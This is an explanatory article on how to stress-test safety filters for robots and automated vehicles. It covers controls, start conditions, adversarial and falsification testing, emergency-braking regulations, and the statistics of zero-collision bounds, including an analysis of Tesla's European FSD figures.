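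A filter can also affect the policy without overriding any of its actions. If both draw random numbers from the same generator, each number the filter draws changes which numbers the policy gets later. Using separate generators for the filter, the policy and the environment prevents this.

The two runs diverge once the filter intervenes. Suppose it stops a robot for two seconds, which keeps the robot from hitting a pedestrian. The delayed robot then runs into someone else on the far side of the room. Both runs count as unsafe, although the filter correctly prevented the first collision. An unnecessary stop can also prevent a later crash by chance, and the pair then counts as fixed.

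To judge a single intervention, testers can save the state just before it and continue from there many times with different seeds, both with and without the intervention. This requires a simulator that can restore a state exactly. Bolla found two robot benchmarks where exact restoration failed.

Paired runs are harder to compare when other road users react. In the cruise-control study, the vehicle ahead follows a fixed speed profile, so both runs of a pair face the same traffic. But no simulated driver has to respond to the filter's braking, so the test can't show whether a car behind the braking vehicle would have hit it. If drivers react, such crashes can appear in the results, but the traffic in the two runs differs once the filter first intervenes. At Xu and Alrifaee's intersection, vehicles that collide also reappear at random entries, so pairs there would be comparable only up to the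 first collision. Testers can then run each start with many seeds and compare the shares of unsafe runs, though they would no longer know which individual runs the filter fixed.

A paired test also can't show how much of a policy's need for a filter comes from training with it. The policy that collided in 98.3% of episodes once its training filter was switched off would make that filter look indispensable, although much of the need arose from training with the filter on. To find out how much, developers would have to train a second policy without the filter and test it too.

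## How do you build a test in which the filter has to act?

The filter has to act if the runs start where a crash is still avoidable and use a policy that would usually crash from there. The runs without the filter then serve as a *positive control*, a comparison that shows the danger was real. If the policy crashes in 90 of 100 runs with the filter off, it will also crash in about 90 with a filter that does nothing, so that filter can't pass the test.

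A good test also needs a *negative control*, a set of runs in which the policy is safe on its own and the filter should not change its actions. Without those runs, a filter that brakes whenever it can could get a perfect score. For example, both of the cart's filters keep the defective policy off the wall, but a run with the competent policy shows that the projecting filter also slows the cart unnecessarily.

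Harmless runs are most informative when they pass close to a hazard. Nearly any filter will leave a robot alone in an empty room.

### Where to start the runs

Suppose each cart run lasts at most 5 seconds and the defective policy always commands 10 m/s. The start distance then determines what we can learn from a run.

| Distance from the wall | Filter off | Correct switching filter |
|---|---|---|
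| 8 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s | Brakes at once, hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 10.5–15 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s | Brakes within half a second and stops in time |
| 55 m | Times out 5 m from the wall | Brakes after 4.5 seconds |
| 100 m | Times out 50 m from the wall | Never acts |

No filter can prevent a collision from the starts at 8 m, so a collision there is not evidence against the filter. At 100 m no filter is needed. At 55 m the filter is needed, but the unfiltered run looks safe because it times out while the cart is still at full speed and can no longer stop. A tester who compares only how the runs end would call the filter's braking unnecessary. A longer time limit fixes this by letting the unfiltered run continue until the collision.

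Random starts mix all of these cases. If a tester draws start distances evenly between 0 and 100 m, 10% of runs end in a crash with a perfect filter and 50% do with a filter that does nothing. The two filters' results differ only in the 40% of runs that start between 10 and 50 m.

If the filter comes with a guarantee, the certified set also matters when choosing where tests start. For example, if the designers assume only 4 m/s² of braking, starts at 12.5 m or farther test the guarantee, while starts between 10 and 12.5 m test whether the filter does better than its guarantee requires.

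Most robots have no stopping-distance formula like v²/(2a), so testers can try many action sequences from a start in simulation. If any of them avoids the failure, the start is recoverable. If none does, the start may be unwinnable or the search may have been too short, and testers should report such starts separately. They can still learn from unwinnable starts by recording impact speed. From 8 m, a working filter cuts the cart's impact speed from 10 to 4.5 m/s, which removes 80% of its kinetic energy.

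Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, chose starts deliberately in order to train a filter. Their filter is a neural network that practises inside a learned model of the robot, where failures cost nothing. The practice runs start from a mixture of three kinds of state:

- ordinary starts of the task
- states from runs that had failed, because the filter still needs practice there
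- states from runs with high reward, because an overcautious filter would do the most damage there

This was tried on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal. With only ordinary starts, failures increased and performance got slightly worse.

This experiment was about training, but the same mixture would suit a test. The failed runs could supply positive controls and the successful runs negative controls, but testers would have to remove the unwinnable states first. When the defective policy drives the cart into the wall from 30.5 m, about a third of the states in that run are less than 10 m from the wall.

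### An unsafe policy

The simplest way to make the filter act is to pair it with a bad driver, as Xu and colleagues did with the undertrained policy in their road-boundary test. Over five runs on each of the four maps, the unfiltered policy had 364 collisions in ten minutes of simulated driving, or about one every 1.6 seconds. With the filter on it had none, so the pass was not vacuous. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee also took their policies from an early stage of training so that the filter would have to act.

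The experiment has some gaps, though. After each collision, the simulator restarted the car at a random speed and a random place on a random route. The unfiltered arm therefore had hundreds of fresh starts, while the filtered arm got a new one only when a car finished its route. The experiment also had no negative control. Xu and colleagues show selected moments when the filter left the policy's action unchanged, but they do not count how often it intervened unnecessarily.

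The cars were also unusually easy to keep safe. They are 16 cm long and can brake at up to 40 m/s², eight times as hard as the cart. At 1 m/s, such a car stops in just over a centimetre, so a filter may still prevent a failure even if it acts late. Xu and colleagues note that a sudden change in the road's shape could leave their filter without a solution, especially under tight limits on acceleration and steering.

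A person can also supply the unsafe commands. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), an operator deliberately steered a real drone at tree trunks and foliage. The filter slowed the drone and pushed it aside, and the drone hit nothing. The demonstration is convincing, but it includes no flights without the filter, since those would have wrecked the drone. So nobody knows how many of the operator's attempts would have ended in a crash without the filter.

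In their simulation, the drone starts at one end of a walled, 20 m long space with pillars, and the policy commands a constant forward acceleration of 2 m/s² for 10 seconds. At that acceleration the drone would cover the 20 m in 4.5 seconds, so without the filter it always hits a pillar or a wall. The table gives the share of runs without a collision when the filter is on.

| Conditions | 3 pillars | 5 pillars | 10 pillars |
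|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, no delay | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Sensor noise (standard deviation 2 cm) | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Sensor noise and a 0.1-second delay | 95.0% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

Because every unfiltered run crashes, the collision rate with the filter on is also the risk ratio. With three pillars and a perfect sensor, that rate is 0.03. The filter is a neural network, and in a separate check it violated its barrier condition at 1.1% of sampled states, so a few crashes are not surprising.

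A policy that accelerates until it hits something can test the filter even though nobody would deploy it, because the claim about the filter covers every policy. But such a crude policy tests only a few kinds of danger. A drone that always flies straight ahead never clips a pillar while turning, and a policy close to release is more likely to fail that way, by cutting a corner or misjudging a gap. A filter could prevent every head-on collision and still miss those failures.

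A test can use several policies to make the filter act. Eisele and colleagues trained their filter on a blend of pure noise and the current policy with added noise. The noise changes slowly, so it pushes the system the same way for many steps instead of cancelling itself out. In a test, the noisy policy makes errors close to those expected in use, while pure noise reaches states that a good policy rarely visits. An undertrained version of the real policy falls between the two.

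### More obstacles

Crowding a scene with obstacles adds hazards without changing the policy. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) did this in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, using a simulated humanoid robot that has to bring its arms to a goal among stationary obstacles. SPARK is a public benchmark for humanoid safety filters. A *collision step* is a time step at which any part of the robot overlaps an obstacle.

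| Filter | Collision steps, 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Distance to goal, 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (barrier condition) | 0 | 35 | 106 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.091 |
| PFM (potential field) | 0 | 258 | 646 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| SMA (sliding mode) | 0 | 168 | 96 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| SSS (sublevel safe set) | 0 | 164 | 136 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.093 |
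| SSA (safe set algorithm) | 166 | 314 | 294 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

Four of the five filters have a perfect score with five obstacles, but none does with 15 or 30. A team that tested only with five obstacles would have had no reason to prefer the CBF filter to PFM, even though PFM spent more than seven times as many steps in collision as the CBF filter with 15 obstacles.

The four zero collision counts are hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues report no runs without a filter. The four filters may each have prevented a collision, or the robot's path may have been clear. SSA's 166 collision steps don't prove that the path was blocked, since SSA itself may have steered the robot into an obstacle. An unfiltered run in each scene would have helped show whether the robot would collide without a filter.

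Adding obstacles did not always increase collisions. Three of the filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, and the best filter changed from CBF to SMA. The arms also ended further from the goal under every filter, so they may have got stuck before they reached the most densely packed obstacles.

In the drone simulation, success rose from 97.0% with three pillars to 99.7% with ten, possibly because a drone in a dense scene meets its first pillar before it has picked up much speed. Testers therefore can't assume that adding obstacles makes a test harder. They have to run the policy without the filter and check whether it crashes more often or at higher speed in the denser scene.

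The humanoid runs also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, which suggests that the constraints sometimes conflicted. Ghosh and colleagues did not count these messages, but a count is useful in a crowded test because conflicts between constraints are one of the main problems that crowding can expose.

### Worse sensors

A filter that works with perfect information may fail when the information is late or noisy. Suppose the cart is moving toward the wall at 10 m/s and its distance reading is 0.3 seconds old. The reading puts the wall 3 m further away than it is. The filter brakes when the reading is 10.5 m, but the cart is 7.5 m from the wall and hits it at 5 m/s.

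Ghosh and colleagues tested noise and delay separately. They left the simulated world unchanged and altered only the distances that the filter received. For noise, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, and for delay, they supplied readings up to 10 steps old. Even a little noise made PFM perform much worse, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. With delayed readings, PFM had the fewest collisions, and SSA had the most at the longest delay. So a filter's rank under one kind of stress is a poor guide to its rank under another. Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary.

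Noise can make a filter safer. In the drone simulation, a little sensor noise raised the success rate from 97.0% to 97.8% with three pillars and from 97.2% to 99.2% with five. The filter divides its laser scan into 32 directions and keeps the shortest distance in each. Random errors make that distance shorter, so every obstacle seems closer and the filter becomes more cautious. A test with only this kind of noise would have put little stress on the filter. Adding a 0.1-second delay did reduce the success rate.

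Errors calculated to mislead the system are a harder test than random ones. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and uses a neural network to work out its position from camera images. Normally, the aircraft stays on the runway from most starts even without a filter, so an ordinary test would have shown almost nothing about the filter. Rober and colleagues therefore changed the images very slightly, calculating each change to mislead the network. With these changes, the aircraft left the runway when unfiltered but stayed on it with the GUARDIAN filter.

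GUARDIAN computes every position and heading that fits the image, given a limit on how much an attacker can change it. It accepts the steering command only if the command is safe for all of them. Otherwise, it picks the command that is best in the worst case. At one point on the runway, some of the possible positions lay beyond the edge, and the filter commanded the hardest right turn available.

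This comparison shows that GUARDIAN helped, but not that a standard filter would have failed. A second experiment compares the two filters directly. A simulated vehicle follows a roughly circular path inside a 10 m square and estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack shifts this estimate toward the centre, so the controller steers the vehicle outward. The vehicle left the square in some runs with a standard filter that treats the estimate as correct, but in none with GUARDIAN. GUARDIAN's guarantee depends on the attack staying within an assumed limit, so a thorough test would also include attacks somewhat above that limit.

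### Searching for failures

Adding obstacles or noise in fixed amounts can miss a rare combination that defeats the filter. *Falsification* looks for such combinations with an optimisation program. For the cart it works like this:

1. Choose what may vary. Let the start be anywhere from 30 to 31 m and the brakes anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², although the filter assumes 5.
2. Define a number that shows how close a run came to failure. Here it is the distance at which the cart begins to brake, minus the distance it needs to stop. A negative number means a crash.
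3. Simulate a run, change the start or the brakes a little, and keep changes that lower the number.
4. Stop when the number falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

A start at 30.5 m with perfect brakes leaves a margin of 0.5 m. With brakes of 4.9 m/s², the margin falls to 0.3 m. If the start also moves to 30.1 m, the margin is −0.1 m, and the cart hits the wall at about 1 m/s. Neither change alone would have caused a crash. The search found the combination by following the decrease in margin, which a record of "no collision" would not have shown.

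Falsification often finds extreme failures. A search for the lowest margin will choose brakes of 4 m/s², which may almost never occur. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely failures instead. At every step of a long run, the search picks a small disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each improbable disturbance. A learning algorithm repeats this many times and gradually finds likely disturbances that cause failures.

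Suppose the cart's braking strength follows a bell curve centered on 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. A value near 4.9 is then about 240,000 times as likely as one near 4.0. Adaptive stress testing would report the crash at 4.9, which is milder but matters far more to someone deciding what to fix.

A search for failures will produce worthless crashes if its limits are too loose. For example, if the search can start the cart at 8 m, it will immediately find a crash that no filter could have prevented. Testers should therefore limit the search to starts from which the cart can recover. They should also replay each failure with the filter off, because a search can just as easily find crashes that the filter caused. Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one, because a different search might have covered other cases.

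Ghosh and colleagues mention several tools for this kind of work, including S-TaLiRo, which searches for runs with a low margin, and Scenic, a language for describing families of test scenes. Their own experiments used fixed stress levels and no search.

### How regulators test emergency brakes

Car safety tests have used this pattern for years. An automatic emergency brake is a switching filter whose nominal policy is the driver. To test it, somebody drives a car at a soft dummy without braking.

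The current US rule is eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. In one test, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. The controlled part of the run begins 5 seconds before the collision would happen:

start distance = 5 s × (speed of the car − speed of the vehicle ahead)

At 80 km/h, the run starts 111 m from the target. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 31 m, so the start is easily recoverable. After the collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator but does not brake. The run ends when the car stops or touches the target, and contact is a failure. In other runs, at 70 to 100 km/h, the driver brakes about a second after the warning, so the rule tests the system with two nominal policies.

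A harder test starts with both vehicles travelling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m apart. The one in front then brakes at up to 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity). In the hardest case, if the car behind can brake at 8 m/s², it has about 1.4 seconds to respond before a collision becomes unavoidable.

The rule also includes negative controls, in which the system must not brake by an extra 0.25 g or more when nothing is in the way. One uses a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, which a radar could mistake for an obstacle. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes the other, in which the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. Both scenes are harmless but look dangerous, so they are much better controls than an empty road.

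Carmakers doubt that two such scenes are enough. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reported an industry alliance's argument that the strict collision tests would make cars brake for no reason and "induce new incremental rear-end collisions". The alliance has an interest in a weaker rule, but its worry is reasonable, because developers will tune their systems to brake early if a test has many ways to fail for braking too late and only two for braking without cause.

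The standard applies to most new cars built from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, the US regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031. The change is still only a proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. NHTSA reports that 2025 models have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it is asking for data on false braking.

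A system can avoid every collision in one scene and none in another. AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022) tested three cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver was not braking. The cars avoided a collision in all 15 runs towards a slow car ahead but collided in all 15 runs towards an oncoming car. In the oncoming runs, one car slowed substantially each time before the impact, while the other two never intervened. Braking alone may not prevent a collision with a car that keeps coming, so all three cars have the same collision count, but impact speed shows that one of them helped.

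### Tuning a filter to its test

Developers who know a test can build a filter that passes it but few others. Suppose the cart travels at 10 m/s in every run. A filter that brakes when the wall is less than 11 m away will pass them all. At 12 m/s the cart needs 14.4 m to stop, so with this filter it will hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

The US rule makes such tuning harder by specifying ranges. A tester can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, so a system has to work at all of them. But the tests take place on a dry, even surface with clean sensors and no rain or fog, so a car could pass them and still do badly on a wet night.

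Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has tried to deal with this. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward systems that work under realistic variation as well as in ideal conditions. A draft of the rules, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2024), describes three levels. The *standard range* is the simplest form of each scene, the *extended range* changes only the speeds and the point of impact, and the *robustness layers* add further complications meant to resemble real traffic. The scheme has applied since January, and the current version of the rules, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), dates from July 2026. A separate Euro NCAP bulletin, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), covers how to check the added layers.

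Developers can also tune a filter to published variations. A simpler defence for researchers who write their own tests is to keep some scenes, policies and types of sensor error out of development and use them once, at the end. This matters most after a search for failures. Once developers have fixed the crashes it found, replaying them shows only that the fixes worked, and a new search is needed to tell whether the filter got better.

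### Why a stress-test score is not an accident rate

The drone filter's 3% collision rate with three pillars doesn't mean that 3% of real flights would end in a crash. Real pilots rarely accelerate at a wall for 10 seconds. A stress test estimates how often the filter fails when the policy needs it, and a forecast for real use also needs the number of demands:

accidents per km = demands per km × share of demands in which the filter fails + accidents per km that the filter causes

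If a policy needs its filter once every 10,000 km and the filter fails in 3% of those cases, there will be one accident that the filter doesn't prevent about every 330,000 km. This figure excludes accidents that the filter causes. To estimate those, testers need long harmless runs, because almost all real driving is harmless, so even a very rare false alarm has many chances to happen.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of demands. Suppose a filter never fails in easy demands and fails in 20% of hard ones. It fails in 10% of all demands in a stress test where half are hard, but in 2% on the road if only a tenth are hard there. Testers can correct for this difference when they know how common each kind of demand is in both places.

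If a search finds 40 crashes in 1,000 simulations, testers can't conclude that the failure rate is 4%, because the search was designed to find crashes and each run depended on the ones before it. To estimate the rate, they would have to draw new runs at random from the conditions they expect in use.

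## How much does a run of zero collisions prove?

Zero collisions in a test doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

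(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Trials without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it. If one trial fails, the same bound takes 473 trials in total.

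Some papers use a two-sided interval, which is more cautious. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%, compared with 13.9% in the table. Testers should state whether their interval is one-sided or two-sided.

A low bound is also a weaker forecast than it sounds. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that 1,000 clean runs will be followed by another 1,000 is only about 50%. A team with good reasons to trust its design can start from a more favourable assumption, but then part of its confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

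### Runs and demands

If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs with its filter on and never collides, we can be 95% confident that the policy and filter together have at most a 0.30% chance of a collision per run. This bound applies only to the same policy, scenes and time limit, and to the same rules about what else can end a run.

For the filter claim, the trials are the demands. If only 12 of the runs contained a demand, the filter has passed 12 trials, and the bound on its failure probability is

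1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

The other 988 runs do not tighten this bound, since the robot would have been safe in them without the filter.

The difference matters when the developers retrain the policy. If the new policy places a demand on the filter in 30% of runs, the same evidence can't rule out a collision rate as high as 0.30 × 22%, or 6.6%, which is 22 times the bound for the old system. Even this figure assumes that the new demands are no harder than the old ones and that the filter causes no collisions itself.

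When 1.2% of runs produce a demand, the team would need about 25,000 runs to collect the 299 demands needed to bound the filter's failure probability below 1%. If every run produced a demand, 299 runs would be enough.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers have long assessed industrial safety systems by demands. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A demand is a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, in which the reactor has to shut down. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software fails on at most one demand in 1,000. This requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and the operator planned to test 5,000.

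The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for such systems in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that rarely have to act, it expresses these targets as the *average probability of dangerous failure on demand*. The last two columns below come from applying the zero-failure formula to the upper limit of each level.

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Clean demands needed, 95% confidence | Clean demands needed, 99% confidence |
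|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to under 10% | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to under 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

With 12 clean demands, the filter in the example falls short of even the lowest level.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because the standard defines this probability as *unavailability*, the chance that the system cannot perform its function when a demand occurs. A broken sensor that nobody has noticed makes a system unavailable, but a filter that runs normally and chooses the wrong action is available and still fails. For this reason, *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that the failure probability measured in a software test is not the quantity in the standard.

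Most robot filters would also belong in the high-demand or continuous mode, since the low-demand mode covers systems with at most one demand a year, according to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*. In high-demand or continuous mode, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one robot running day and night.

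### When trials are not independent

Some engineers object to applying this arithmetic to software because a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* attributes the randomness to the inputs, since nobody knows which situations will arise next. Daniels and Tudor criticised the independent-trial model in 2022, and Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples violate the model's conditions. Robot tests can easily violate those conditions too.

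Repeating the same scene is the most common way to end up with runs that aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 collision-free runs consist of 10 scenes with 100 random seeds each, and the seeds change only the sensor noise. If the scene's layout determines whether the filter fails, the test contains only 10 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 26% instead of 0.30%. If the noise determines it, the bound is 0.30% for these 10 scenes, but other scenes may be worse. The collision counts can't show which case applies, because there are no failures to check for clustering by scene. The closest distance to an obstacle in each run is more informative. If it barely changes between seeds of the same scene, the repeats add little evidence.

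*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) aims to estimate the expected success over all the scenes its generator can produce. It distinguishes the number of randomised scenes from the number of attempts at each task, because only testing more scenes can show how much results vary from scene to scene.

Several demands in one run cause a similar problem. A robot that keeps creeping toward the same wall produces many demands from a single approach, and a filter that handles the first will probably handle the rest. If the 12 runs contained 60 such demands, treating them as independent would wrongly lower the bound from 22% to 4.9%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, warns that each job depends on the state the earlier ones left behind. It recommends using whole runs as the statistical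 unit or modelling the dependence. For a filter, the cautious choice is to count each run with at least one demand as one trial.

### Decisions made after the test

Counting every intervention as a demand makes the bound too low. In Park, Sung and Ahn's intersection test with five vehicles, the bound is 7.6% if all 38 cases with an intervention are counted, but 18% if only the 15 in which the filter prevented a collision are counted.

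Deciding after a test which failures count can make a filter look safer than it is. Suppose a filter faces 300 demands and three end in a crash, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6% on the crash rate. If the team then decides that all three starts were unrecoverable, it has 297 demands without a crash and a bound of 1.0%. The decision may be correct, but nobody examined the 297 successes as closely. Testers can avoid this bias by checking whether each start is recoverable before they run the filter.

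Repeating a test until it passes is also misleading. A filter that fails on 1% of demands has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 demands without a failure. If its developers rerun the test with new seeds after every failure, they have a better than even chance of a pass within 14 attempts, without improving the filter.

Littlewood and Wright propose that when developers fix the fault, the new test should still count the old failure, because repeating the original test would ignore the evidence that the first version was unreliable. In the reactor example, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635 demands, more than the original test required. A failure near the end of the test adds only about 2,000 demands. The rule does not account for repairs that introduce a new and worse fault.

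### From stress scenes to real use

The reactor test had a simulator that everyone involved accepted as statistically representative of real demands. After a stress test, testers have to weight the results by how common each kind of demand is in use:

failure probability in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of real demands of a given kind, and p is the filter's failure probability for that kind. After a test with no failures, every estimate of p is zero, so testers have to use w to weight the highest value of p that the evidence allows for each kind.

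Suppose a filter passes 150 easy and 150 hard demands, and 90% of demands in use are easy. By the rule of three, a clean record is still plausible as long as

150 × p_easy + 150 × p_hard ≤ 3

In the worst case for real use, the filter fails in 2% of easy demands and never in hard ones. Easy demands make up 90% of real use, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. A representative sample of 300 demands would have given a bound of 1.0%. In general, the bound is about three times the largest value of w/n, where w is the share of real demands that are of a given kind and n is the number of demands of that kind in the test.

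The hard demands don't lower the bound in this calculation, because it assumes nothing about how the filter's failure rates in hard and easy demands compare. If the testers can justify assuming that the filter fails at least as often in hard demands as in easy ones, the worst case is a failure rate of 1% in both, and the bound falls to 1.0%. They need evidence for this, since scenes that look harder sometimes aren't, as with the drone among the pillars.

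Weighting fails when a kind of demand is missing from the test. If 5% of real demands involve glass doors and the test had none, the bound can't be lower than 5%, because the filter may fail at every glass door. It also fails if the categories are too broad. "Wet road" could mean a damp surface in the test and deep puddles in use. The weights depend on the policy, so developers have to measure them again after retraining it.

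### Tesla's zero in Europe

Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving", steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence for European regulators, reports over 793,000 test miles in eight European countries with zero collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Tesla had published the material by September 1, 2026, and it comes from documents sent to EU member states in early April (Hesse, 2026, *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*). EU countries may vote on approving the system on December 15, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a European road-safety organisation.

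If the collision rate per mile is r, the probability of no collisions over d miles is e^(−r × d). This probability falls to 5% when r is about 3/d, so 3/d is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 793,000 miles, the bound is 3.8 collisions per million miles. The detailed section of the same document gives the distance as 993,940 miles, which lowers the bound to 3.0.

Tesla's own figures show that zero collisions here prove little. The table combines the test mileage with the collision rates of customers' cars from January to October 2025. The manual drivers' cars had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

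| Road type | European test miles (millions) | Collisions per million miles, manual driving in Europe | Collisions per million miles, FSD in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Arterial road | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Main urban street | 0.24 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Local street | 0.06 | 2.52 | 2.05 |
| **Expected collisions over the test miles** | | **1.04** | **0.86** |

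Tesla's European test of FSD had no collisions, but ordinary drivers would have been expected to have only about one over the same mix of roads, with a 35% chance of having none. In North America, FSD had 1,535 collisions in 1.9 billion miles. At those rates, it would have had a 43% chance of having no collisions in the European test. Tesla would have needed about 2.9 million miles without a collision to show that FSD is safer than ordinary drivers. Trained operators in its test fleet also drove 1.95 million miles manually without a collision.

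The bound applies to the car and the supervising driver together. The driver acts much like a safety filter, and separate tests on fixed routes in six cities suggest how much the system relied on the driver. Drivers took over in 2,267 of about 233,000 scenario tests to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. Tesla does not say how many of these tests would have ended in a collision without the takeover.

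Tesla also reports zero "safety-critical events" on the fixed routes. If the scenario tests were independent, the bound would be about 0.0013% per test. But the tests come from 611 drives on six routes, so the cars met the same junctions repeatedly. If each drive is one trial, the bound is 0.49% per drive. If each route is one trial, the bound for a new route is 39%.

The result also depends on the definition of a collision. Tesla counts one only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, so a scrape may not count. For older cars without active safety features, the document lists zero minor collisions in 18.8 million European highway miles, with an upper limit of 0.196 per million. Elsewhere, Tesla says that these cars don't record minor collisions, so the limit is meaningless.

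Customer driving has since produced far more data. Hesse reports Tesla's figure of over a million kilometres a day in five EU countries, so customers cover more than the test distance every two days. Tesla says a crash is 4.1 times less likely with the system than in manual driving, over 100 million km. That distance is enough to estimate a crash rate instead of only bounding it, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic or time of day.

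### How many trials robot researchers recommend

Many robotics papers don't provide the numbers needed for a bound. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a reported rate is based on.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, ran 10 episodes per task and warns that this is too few for conclusions about a single task. It recommends at least 100, which narrows the 95% interval around a success rate of 50% to about ±10 percentage points. That is reasonable for comparing how well policies do a task, but 100 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of almost 3%.

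Comparing two filters takes even more trials when failures are rare. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference). By the same method, distinguishing a 1% collision rate from a 0.5% one takes about 4,700 trials per filter. Sequential tests can reduce the number by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Their error calculation has to account for the planned checks, so a team can't simply stop when the results look good.

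The method of calculation also matters when the failure probability is near zero. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability of learned policies, because common approximations can be much too narrow there. With no failures, its one-sided version gives the formula at the start of this section. Tesla says it uses the exact method for its fixed routes, but its printed limits match the Wilson approximation. For two passes in two tests, Tesla gives a lower limit of 34% on the pass rate, while the exact two-sided limit is 16%.

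Simulation can supply many more trials, but a bound from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to get an interval for real performance. The interval is valid only if the real environments are independent random samples from the conditions of use, so a few hand-picked demonstrations would not be enough.

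A useful report of zero collisions gives the number of runs, independent scenes and runs with a demand, along with the bound for each claim. For the example above, it might read: "There were no collisions in 1,000 runs, each in a different random scene, so the upper 95% bound on the collision rate is 0.30% per run. Twelve runs contained a demand, so the upper 95% bound on filter failure is 22% per run with a demand."
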